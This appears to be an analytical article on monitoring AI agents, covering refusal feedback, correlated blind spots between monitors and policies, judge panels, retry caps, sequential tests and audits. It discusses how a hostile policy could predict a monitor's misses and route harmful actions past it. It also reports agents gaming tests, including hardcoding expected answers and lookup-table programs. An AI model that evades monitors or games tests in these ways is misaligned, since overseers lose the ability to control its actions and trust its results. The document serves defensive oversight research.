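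A pass is also a reply, and an agent doing ordinary work continues after each one, so its history mixes passes and refusals even if every refusal is bare. Suppose the agent submits up to 100 actions and its operator stops it at the third refusal. Counting every possible history gives 166,750 candidate actions, too many for a guarantee at ε = 0.0001. If the operator stops it at the first refusal, there are only 100 candidates and the bound is 1 percent. Nakkiran and Błasiok give a simpler but looser bound of s^k × ε for an agent that submits up to s actions and is stopped at the kth refusal.

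### A holdout set that analysts can reuse

Dwork and colleagues worked on a problem in statistics. Analysts often set aside some data, called a holdout set, to check conclusions they have drawn from the rest. The first check is trustworthy because the conclusion doesn't depend on the holdout data. If the analyst uses the result to adjust the conclusion and then checks again, the new conclusion does depend on the holdout data. After many rounds, the analyst may have fitted the conclusion to quirks of the holdout set, which is called overfitting.

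The demonstration used artificial data. Each run had 20,000 records, split equally between a training set and a holdout set, with 10,000 variables of pure noise. The labels were random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 percent. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was at least one standard deviation from zero, in the same direction, in both sets. About 5 percent of the variables should pass this test by chance. The analyst then predicted each label by a vote of up to 500 of the variables it had kept.

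With 500 variables, the measured accuracy was over 63 percent on both the training and holdout sets. A typical chosen variable would predict only about 50.6 percent of the holdout labels by itself. But the analyst had used the holdout set to pick the variables, so their small chance correlations with the holdout labels all favored the correct answer and added up.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can use the training data freely but can query the holdout set only through the algorithm, for instance by asking for a model's accuracy. Thresholdout calculates the average on each set and compares the difference with a threshold plus random noise. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, which the analyst could already calculate. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average with fresh noise added and deducts one from a budget. It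 stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

The noise makes the replies differentially private, meaning that changing any single record would barely change the probability of any reply. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual records can't fit a model to chance patterns in them. When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04, the overfitting essentially disappeared, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables did help predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The settings in both experiments were less strict than the proof requires.

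An overseer could use Thresholdout for a hidden test suite that scores an agent's work many times. It is less suited to a monitor that must pass or refuse a single action, because it protects averages over many records. It also doesn't help when the test cases leave out a certain kind of harm, since a model can score well on fresh cases from the same source and still cause that harm.

### How many queries a data set can support

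*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), a companion paper by the same group, examines how many averages an analyst can safely request from n records. If the analyst chooses all the queries in advance, the number can grow exponentially with n. If each query can depend on earlier answers and the answers are exact, the number grows only in proportion to n in the worst case. Adding independent noise to every answer raises it to roughly n². Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 records would support on the order of 10,000 adaptive queries with exact answers and 100 million with noisy ones.

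Hardt and Ullman, and later Steinke and Ullman, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no algorithm with a reasonable running time can answer many more than n² queries from an adversary who already knows the true distribution of the data. An algorithm allowed to run for time exponential in the number of variables could answer nearly exponentially many. Thresholdout can efficiently answer exponentially many, but only if fewer than about n² of them overfit and use up the budget.

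A monitor that replies only "pass" or "fail" avoids the limit if the process stops after one or a few attempts pass. Nakkiran and Błasiok show that, for many standard tests, the amount of holdout data needed in this case grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. In their setup, the analyst never sees how close a failed hypothesis came to passing, so it can't pick out near misses and combine them into a hypothesis that passes.

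### Do reused tests inflate scores in practice?

The theory covers the worst case, and ordinary research has mostly turned out better. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues pointed to Kaggle, a company that runs data analysis competitions, as clear evidence of overfitting. Competitors there could submit many models and see each score before a final evaluation on unused data. But in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. The same year, Recht and colleagues made new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Models were less accurate on the new tests, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over, so reusing the old tests was probably not the main cause of the drop.

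*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tests whether the same holds for AI agents that do machine-learning research. For up to several hundred rounds, agents based on Claude Opus changed a training program and had the resulting model scored on a hidden validation set. Across eight tasks, the validation scores stayed close to the scores on holdout data that the agents never queried.

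The researchers then replaced the numerical score with a single bit, which showed only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight tasks. They seem to have been choosing between broad strategies that differed widely in performance, so the exact score added little.

A one-bit reply also made a formal guarantee possible. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the chance that the measured accuracy of a model fixed in advance is wrong by 4.7 percentage points is at most about one in two billion, which stays below 1 percent even after multiplying by 14 million. A guarantee that started at one in 10,000 would be too weak to be useful after the same multiplication. A tighter calculation for the five classification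 tasks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were between 0 and 1.9 points. Evaluators can offset a longer history by adding test examples, but an overseer judging one action has no average to make more precise in this way.

Some apparent overfitting comes from the way performance is measured. Earlier research agents had often got worse when they searched for longer. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on 30 Kaggle competitions with agents that measured their own performance on data splits they chose. On average, these agents beat 56.8% of leaderboard entries after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. With a fixed external evaluator that hid the correct answers, the average rose from 71.8% at 24 hours to 76.0% at 72. Picking the final model on the data used throughout the search worked almost as well as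 picking it on unseen data. Most of the earlier decline must therefore have come from lucky splits and faulty measurements, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that real overfitting could appear as agents get more computing power.

Agents can overfit badly when they have the means and a strong incentive to do so. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score no matter what. In several of these tasks, they made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. The validation result was then more than 10 percent better than the holdout result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

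Coding agents can exploit test feedback without being asked to. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 large programs, from data parsers to an operating system, and let them run visible tests as often as they liked. Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Giving the agents more search steps didn't reliably close the gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the visible test inputs in a table. Repeated feedback probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time.

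These results suggest that an overseer can usually trust a reused test when agents see only its scores and look for solutions that work in general. A policy that tries to get a harmful action past a monitor is closer to the adversary in the theory, so the low rates of overfitting among ordinary researchers are not evidence about it.

### What an honest agent needs from a refusal

Refusals without reasons can hinder an honest agent. In the opening example, 18 of the 113 refused actions were acceptable. An agent that is told only "refused" can't tell whether it broke a rule, lacked permission or triggered a false alarm. It may give up on legitimate work, or guess at changes until one passes, which uses up more tries. If the monitor gives a reason, an honest agent can fix the problem or ask the user for permission.

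Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a related benefit in agents that could run code, read the error messages and correct their work within one attempt. After three hours, these agents scored 5.5 points higher than a version limited to a single step per attempt. The advantage shrank to 2.3 points after 72 hours because the single-step version used the output of its earlier attempts. The error messages came from running the code, not from the evaluator, so an agent can get detailed feedback on whether something works without learning how the evaluator judges it.

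Detailed replies can also reveal the answers, as happened by accident in an ordinary software project. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, asked two agents to write a program that matches transcripts of Quran recitation to the correct verses. After each run, a failure report listed the verses the program should have found. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into its program, many of them answers to particular test recordings, while Claude Code wrote in none.

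The researchers then removed the expected answers from the reports, added hidden test recordings, told the agents about them and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, the experiment can't show how much the shorter reports contributed. Codex did good work without the answers, with an average error of 0.085 in finding and separating verses on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code.

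An overseer has several options between a bare refusal and a full explanation. The description-length argument counts only the ways in which replies can differ, so attaching the same complete list of rules to every refusal does not raise the bound. Naming the specific rule does raise it, but the overseer can limit the increase by doing so only once. If the monitor names one of 20 rules at the first refusal and gives bare refusals afterwards, ten tries can reach 1 + 9 × 20 = 181 candidates. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is 1.8 percent, whereas naming a rule every time leaves no bound. The overseer can also send the full explanation to a person instead of the agent.

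Another option is to use one evaluation for feedback and another for the decision. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of agents that improve language models, the agent receives complete records of how its model did on one set of benchmarks, so it can see whether a failure came from a missing skill or a badly formatted answer. The reported score comes from a second set that the agent never sees, and a model that improves only on the first set has learned to fit the feedback. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) keeps a single evaluation set but tells the agent only whether each change was accepted, and sets its statistical tests to allow for every possible history of those decisions.

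A monitored agent could have a similar arrangement, with one monitor that explains its refusals and a second that refuses without explanation. The explanations would help the agent correct honest mistakes without directly revealing what the second monitor would allow. But if the two monitors share blind spots, whatever the agent learns about the first also improves its chances of getting past the second.

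## Can a system find a monitor's blind spots without querying it?

Counting refusals limits what a policy can learn from the monitor, but not what the policy already knows. If the policy resembles the monitor, or can run a model that does, it can predict which of its drafts the monitor would refuse, discard them privately, and submit one that looks likely to pass. The operator may then have no retries to limit or refusals to audit.

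How much the policy gains depends on how often the two models miss the same actions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of bad actions and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the monitor and the policy's stand-in for it each miss q = 5 percent of bad actions, and the policy drafts only harmful actions. It needs 20 drafts on average to find one that the stand-in passes. The chance that the monitor also passes that draft is the joint share divided by q, which simplifies to q + ρ(1 − q):

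| Correlation between misses | Chance that the selected draft passes | Unselected drafts the policy would have to submit for the same chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 33.5% | 8 |
| 0.6 | 62% | 19 |
| 1 | 100% | no number is enough |

When 15 language models judged whether factual claims were true, Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.25 and 0.42, depending on the method and the pairs of models. Those models had error rates far above 5 percent, so the table only illustrates how large the effect could be.

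The bound of tε from the last section also becomes uninformative here. With a correlation of 0.3, the selected draft has a 33.5 percent chance of passing, so ε is at least 33.5 percent and the bound exceeds 100 percent by the third try.

An operator can keep the monitor's weights, instructions and training examples away from the policy. This prevents the policy from running an exact copy, but models trained on largely the same data may still behave alike.

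### Why the same input can fool different models

Researchers first noticed this problem in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that many images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with different settings, and even those trained on a separate set of images, an effect called transfer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) added that the fooled networks often gave the same wrong answer. It suggested that networks trained by the usual methods all learn to resemble the same simple classifier, even from different samples of the same data.

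The leading explanation since then comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Images contain patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right label. These patterns are brittle, meaning a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same brittle patterns, so a change that misleads one will often mislead the other. To test this, the researchers made a training set in which only brittle patterns matched the labels, so every label looked wrong to a person. A model trained on it still classified ordinary images well.

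Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, dispute how general these patterns are. They compared ordinary training on labelled images with three methods that learn from images without labels. In the worst of the four cases, brittle patterns from the CIFAR-10 image set gave only 31 percent of the accuracy that full images gave, compared with 79 percent for robust patterns. Adversarial examples hardly transferred between models trained by different methods. A monitor trained very differently from the policy might therefore share fewer blind spots with it, though this evidence comes from small image models.

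Researchers also disagree about what two models must have in common for an attack on one to work on the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that similar behaviour is enough. If two networks give the same output for every input, the same inputs must fool both, even if the networks work differently inside. Changes made directly to one network's internal representations usually don't transfer unless the two sets of representations line up. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes transfer to the way networks arrange overlapping features internally. In its experiments, the transfer rate was 98 percent between models with very similar arrangements, 33 percent in an intermediate case and 5 percent between models trained on data with unrelated features. Networks with similar arrangements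 probably also behave similarly, so these results don't settle the disagreement.

For an overseer, both accounts imply much the same thing, that an attack that works on one monitor is more likely to work on a similar one. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) supports this. It studied 60 detectors of faked images and found more transfer between those that shared an architecture, pretraining or training data. Making monitors more robust doesn't necessarily make them more different, since *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that hardening classifiers in the same way can align their remaining weak spots.

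Most of this research concerns small changes to images. An agent has less freedom than someone altering pixels, because its harmful action still has to work after any change. Ordinary mistakes by language models are closer to what a monitor has to catch than altered images are.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Mistakes that the policy and the monitor share matter even if the policy never searches for them. An honest policy may propose a harmful action because it overlooks the harm, and a monitor based on a similar model may overlook it too. A hostile policy knows that the action is harmful and only has to predict that the monitor will miss it. A capable model might predict this even if it isn't prone to the same mistake. Studies of correlated errors are therefore more informative about honest policies than about hostile ones.

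*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But that doesn't explain why some pairs of models agree much more than others.

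Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one, after adjusting for other characteristics. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. On the smaller leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with an increase in agreement more than twice as large as that for a shared company.

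Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It compares the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement expected if their errors were independent, c_exp:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64 percent of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3 percent of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent of questions, κ is 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar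 errors. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

They also asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models without giving the judges reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, though, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent. These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

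*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, tests whether a model accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. The test adjusts for how lenient each judge is, because a lenient judge would accept many wrong answers whichever model wrote them. It also adjusts for how convincing each model's errors are. An operator could apply the same test before using a model to monitor a copy of itself.

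Iyengar's data show overlap among models that answer questions as well as among models that judge the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their success rates on 128 mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, each model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Combining their answers raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points, compared with about five if their failures had been independent. The same problems were hard for both models, but these results don't show whether they gave the same wrong answers. The earlier finding that a third of the wrong answers (from a set of 11,015) fooled at least six of eight judges is more direct evidence of shared mistakes.

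### When adding judges makes things worse

If judges made independent errors, a panel of nine could be far more reliable than any one of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate. The reference label for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people. To measure how much the panel's errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their effective number is

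k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, the effective number of judges is 2.2. Adding more judges with the same φ could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The formula describes how much an average of votes varies, so it doesn't convert directly into an error rate for majority decisions, but those decisions were also disappointing. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the 1,000 items in the main set, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. An operator would need labelled examples to know which judge was best.

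Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items in the main set, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Giving more accurate judges more weight hardly helped, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Some of the disagreement with the reference labels reflects ambiguous sentences, but on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.7.

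A panel can also do worse than a single reading. Majority voting lowers the precision ceiling, as Iyengar showed, if it multiplies wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones, and the formula for that ceiling explains why. Let p be the share of candidate answers that are right, T the share of right answers that the panel accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Precision is then

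pT / (pT + (1 − p)F) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (F/T))

For a given p, only the ratio F/T matters. These are the changes when Iyengar replaced one reading by a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine:

| Question set | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Ratio F/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | ×1.052 | ×1.026 | up about 2.5% |
| Graduate-level science | ×0.75 | ×1.07 | down about 30% |

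On the mathematics set, the acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The extra readings lowered the precision ceiling for 61 percent of the problems, though the average ceiling barely changed. On the science set, the extra readings raised the ceiling for 86 percent of the questions.

The difference arises because a majority amplifies whichever verdict is more common for a given answer. In one of Iyengar's invented examples, 60 percent of wrong answers have a 75 percent chance of acceptance on any reading, and the rest have a 5 percent chance. A single reading accepts 47 percent of wrong answers on average, but the majority of a very large number of readings accepts 60 percent. Suppose 40 percent of all answers are right, and judges always accept nine-tenths of those and always refuse the rest. Extra readings then leave the verdicts on right answers unchanged while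 more wrong answers are accepted, so precision falls from 56 to 50 percent. If every right answer instead has a 60 percent chance of acceptance, the majority eventually accepts them all, and precision rises from 46 to 53 percent.

That last result is not reassuring to an overseer who suspects that the policy is hostile. In that case only the miss rate matters, and the panel has raised it from 47 to 60 percent.

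An operator can also require every monitor to pass an action before the action runs. Suppose three monitors each miss 5 percent of bad actions, including a shared blind spot of 2 percent, and otherwise err independently. A majority rule then misses 2.3 percent of bad actions and a unanimous rule just over 2.0 percent. Neither rule can catch the 2 percent that all three monitors miss. The unanimous rule also raises more false alarms. If each monitor independently refuses 2 percent of acceptable actions, the unanimous rule refuses 5.9 percent of them, compared with 0.1 percent under the majority rule.

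Correlations between pairs of monitors don't determine the size of the blind spot that all the monitors share. Suppose each of three monitors misses 100 out of 1,000 bad actions, and every pair has exactly ten misses in common. Each pair's errors are then independent. If the errors of all three were fully independent, we would expect them to have one miss in common, but the actual number could be anywhere from zero to ten.

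*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports this gap in real data. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent), more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No vote or selection among the models' answers can be right on those problems. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

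### Choosing a monitor with different blind spots

The easiest change is to use a monitor from another developer. This may mean paying a second supplier, sending it sensitive data or accepting a less accurate monitor. The measured benefits are small. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, choosing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly.

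Diversity might matter more for monitors that rarely miss. At error rates of around 20 percent, much of the overlap between Gorbett and colleagues' probes would have occurred even with independent errors. If two monitors each miss 5 percent of bad actions, the formula gives a joint miss rate of 1.96 percent at a correlation of 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 brings the joint rate to 1.49 percent, cutting it by about a quarter. Halving one monitor's miss rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would help more, lowering the joint rate to 1.35 percent. An operator therefore shouldn't accept a much worse monitor just because it comes from another company. These studies compared companies and model families, whose training data may overlap heavily, so they don't show what a monitor trained on truly different data could achieve.

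A second monitor could also examine different evidence, such as the policy's internal activations or the files an action changes, instead of the policy's own description of its actions. Using a different type of judge may not be enough if it reads the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of those errors may reflect unstated conventions in the human ratings, which no judge could have known.

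Reading activations has had mixed results. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, after adjusting both methods to accept the same share of claims. The share of false claims that both members of a pair accepted was 13.3 percent for the answers and 9.1 percent for the probes. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. Probes need labelled examples and access to a model's internals, and operators have to refit them for each new model. These probes judged factual claims, so the results don't show how well a probe would detect harmful intent in a policy.

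Outcome checks differ more fundamentally from a judge that reads a proposal. An operator can run an action on a copy of the files and test whether any protected data changed, whatever the action appeared to do. Predicting how a language model will react to a description doesn't help a policy if the check ignores the description. The support is strongest for sound checks, such as the proof checkers described earlier, while a policy can learn or guess what ordinary program tests leave out. Outcome checks also require a safe place to run the action and a precise definition of harm. They can't undo a message that has already been sent, and they may miss damage that appears weeks later.

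An operator who combines monitors should measure the share of bad actions that all of them miss, using actions from the policy they will oversee. Picking one monitor at random from a pool gives little protection against actions in a blind spot that the whole pool shares. Labelled bad actions are scarce, but some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately about pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and its opposite. If two models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Depending on the data set, this check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models in a pair accepted. It can't expose an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

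## What do limits on retries and audits of refused attempts achieve?

The simplest defence against retries is a cap, which stops the run after a set number of tries. If the monitor's miss rate is q, the chance of a miss in k tries is at most kq, so an overseer who wants to keep the total risk below R can allow about R/q tries. With a miss rate of 0.1 percent and a total risk of 1 percent, that is ten tries. The monitor in the opening example misses 5 percent of bad actions, so even one try exceeds a 1 percent risk, and no cap can bring it down to that level.

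The overseer usually can't tell which actions are attempts at harm, so a practical cap counts all refusals, including false alarms. Suppose an honest agent takes 2,000 actions in a session and the monitor refuses 1 percent of acceptable actions, or 20 on average. A cap that ends the session at the 20th refusal would stop 53 percent of such sessions, while a cap of 32 would stop fewer than 1 percent. If the monitor also misses 5 percent of bad actions, a hostile policy that submits only bad actions has a 64 percent chance of getting one through before its 20th refusal and an 81 percent chance before its 32nd. In this example, the cap of 32 rarely interrupts honest work but gives very little protection.

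A limit on consecutive refusals interferes less with honest work. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row during those 2,000 actions is 0.2 percent. The true figure is probably higher, because an honest agent may try several versions of the same harmless command and get a false alarm on each. A consecutive count also resets every time an action passes, so it can't limit the total number of refusals over a long session. Claude Code combines both kinds of limit, pausing after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

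### What a cap should count

Login systems have the same problem with people who guess passwords. NIST, the US government's standards agency, sets limits for federal systems. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the agency's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. The system must then disable the authenticator until the user has linked it to the account again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering locked accounts, and gives six-digit codes as an example. Some other methods have lower limits:

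| Login method | Chance that one guess passes | Failures allowed in a row | Total risk (kq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit one-time code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Random four-digit PIN, checked on the device | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Fingerprint, without detection of fakes | at most 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Fingerprint or face, with detection of fakes | at most 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

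The real risk can be higher because many people choose PINs that are easy to guess, and the rate for fingerprints and faces applies to strangers who make no effort to imitate the user. Even so, these systems can allow many tries only because each one is very unlikely to succeed. If a monitor misses 5 percent of attempts, the chance of success on the first try is already higher than the highest total in the table.

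NIST also recommends that a successful login clear the earlier failures. This makes sense for logins, because a correct code is strong evidence of the user's identity. A monitor's approval of an action is much weaker evidence that an agent is honest, since a hostile agent also takes harmless actions. If an overseer copied this rule, an agent could clear its record of refusals by doing ordinary work.

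A better rule to copy is that sending the user a new code does not restart the count. For an agent, the equivalent of a new code is a new session. Suppose an overseer allows ten tries per session and has a miss rate of 0.1 percent, so the chance of at least one miss in a session is about 1 percent. If 100 sessions pursue the same harmful outcome, they get 1,000 tries in total, and the chance of at least one miss rises to 63 percent. The count therefore has to follow the task across sessions, branches and copies of the agent. If the overseer can't tell which sessions belong to the same task, the count can follow the principal, the person or organisation the agents work for. The disadvantage is that false alarms from all of the principal's honest work then add to one count, and a single faulty agent could stop all the others.

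### Weighing passes as well as refusals

Twenty refusals are much more worrying in a session of 40 actions than in one of 2,000, but a cap on refusals treats both sessions the same. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test that also takes into account the actions the monitor allowed. After each observation, the tester calculates the likelihood of the whole record under each of two hypotheses, and stops when the ratio of the two likelihoods reaches a threshold.

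Suppose the monitor refuses 2 percent of honest agents' actions and 50 percent of hostile agents' actions, which mix bad attempts with ordinary work. A hostile agent's action is then 25 times as likely to be refused as an honest agent's (0.50/0.02), and about half as likely to pass (0.50/0.98). The overseer can score each agent by adding the natural logarithms of these ratios, so each refusal adds 3.22 and each pass subtracts 0.67. If scores start at zero and the overseer stops any agent whose score reaches 6.9, two refusals in a row are not enough (6.4), but three are (9.7), even with up to four passes between them.

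The threshold of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. A hostile agent is at least 1,000 times as likely as an honest one to produce any given record that reaches it. Summed over all such records, an honest agent's chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most a thousandth of a hostile agent's, and therefore at most 0.1 percent, however long the session lasts. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

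A high score doesn't prove that an agent is hostile. If one agent in 10,000 is hostile, an agent whose record is exactly at the threshold has only about a 9 percent chance of being hostile. That is still a good reason to pause the agent and audit its work.

Wald's test works less well for an agent whose behaviour changes. An agent can turn harmful mid-session, for instance after reading a malicious instruction on a web page. After 98 passes and two refusals, the score is about −60, and it would take 21 refusals in a row to reach the threshold. The overseer may therefore prefer CUSUM, a version of the test that never lets the score fall below zero. Quality engineers use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

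CUSUM gives up the 0.1 percent guarantee, because an honest agent gets a fresh chance to reach the threshold every time its score returns to zero. This table compares it with a cap. The monitor has a false alarm rate of 2 percent and a miss rate of 5 percent, honest sessions last 2,000 actions, and the hostile policy submits only bad actions from the start:

| Rule for stopping the agent | Honest sessions stopped | Chance of a miss before the stop |
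|---|---|---|
| 20 refusals in total | over 99.9% | 64% |
| CUSUM score of 6.9 | about 20% | 14% |
| CUSUM score of 10 | about 1% | 19% |

Both CUSUM rules do far better than the cap in this example, but the example favours them because it assumes that false alarms are independent and that the hostile policy makes its attempts close together. If a policy attempts harm only rarely, the monitor refuses it about as often as it refuses an honest agent, and the score stays low. The overseer still needs audits or a limit on the total to deal with slow attempts.

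### Detecting network scanners from failed connections

Network security provides a real test of the method. People looking for vulnerable servers often scan a network by trying to connect to many of its addresses. They don't know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail, whereas ordinary visitors mostly connect to servers that exist.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, assumed that 80 percent of connections succeed for ordinary visitors and 20 percent for scanners. Each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by four, and each success divides it by four. Their targets of a 1 percent false alarm rate and a 99 percent detection rate put the threshold at 99. Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64 and four give 256, so the test needs at least four connections to identify a scanner.

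They replayed a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and compared the test with two existing systems. The laboratory's configuration of Bro flagged a source after it tried 20 different addresses, but for some common services it counted only failed connections. Snort flagged any source that contacted five addresses within 60 seconds.

| | Wald's test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
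| Average addresses tried before detection | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Share of scanners detected | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Share of flagged sources that were scanners | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |

The speed comparison is more reliable than the detection rates. Nobody knew for certain which sources were scanners, so the researchers counted the 121 that Bro had flagged and another 692 whose connections had mostly failed. Wald's test also identifies scanners by their failed connections, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning is nearly circular. But the test also caught all 121 of the scanners Bro had flagged, after an average of 4.0 addresses, compared with 21.4 for Bro.

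The test also initially flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently ordinary sources. Three were answering connections that the laboratory had started, an error that is easy to correct. Another 29 were web crawlers and proxies, which can have many failed connections for innocent reasons. An overseer should likewise expect some kinds of honest work by agents to trigger far more false alarms than average.

Jung and colleagues counted only the first connection to each address. An overseer could likewise leave identical resubmissions out of an agent's score, because an honest agent stuck on a false alarm may repeat itself. The repeats should still count toward a cap on retries, since a monitor that makes random errors could approve the same bad action the second time. Jung and colleagues' test also treats each source address as a separate visitor, so it can't detect a scan split among many addresses. Similarly,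 a count that covers only one session would miss retries spread across several.

The faster test identified nearly 14,000 scanners in one day, most of them probably computers infected with worms, but the laboratory's blocking system couldn't handle thousands of blocks a day. Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, combined a sequential test with a limit on how quickly a computer could make new connections. A similar limit for agents would restrict how many times they could try while a person is deciding what to do.

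### Auditing refused attempts

A count of refusals can only suggest that an agent is hostile, but if an audit establishes that a refused action was actually bad, that single refusal is enough to end the run.

Suppose a policy submits bad actions until one passes. The overseer audits each refusal with probability a, and every audit recognises the bad action and ends the run. On each try, the action passes with probability q. With probability (1 − q)a, the monitor refuses it and an audit ends the run. Otherwise the monitor refuses it without an audit, and the policy is back where it started. If P is the policy's total chance of success over unlimited tries, then

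P = q + (1 − q)(1 − a)P

and solving for P gives

P = q / (q + (1 − q)a)

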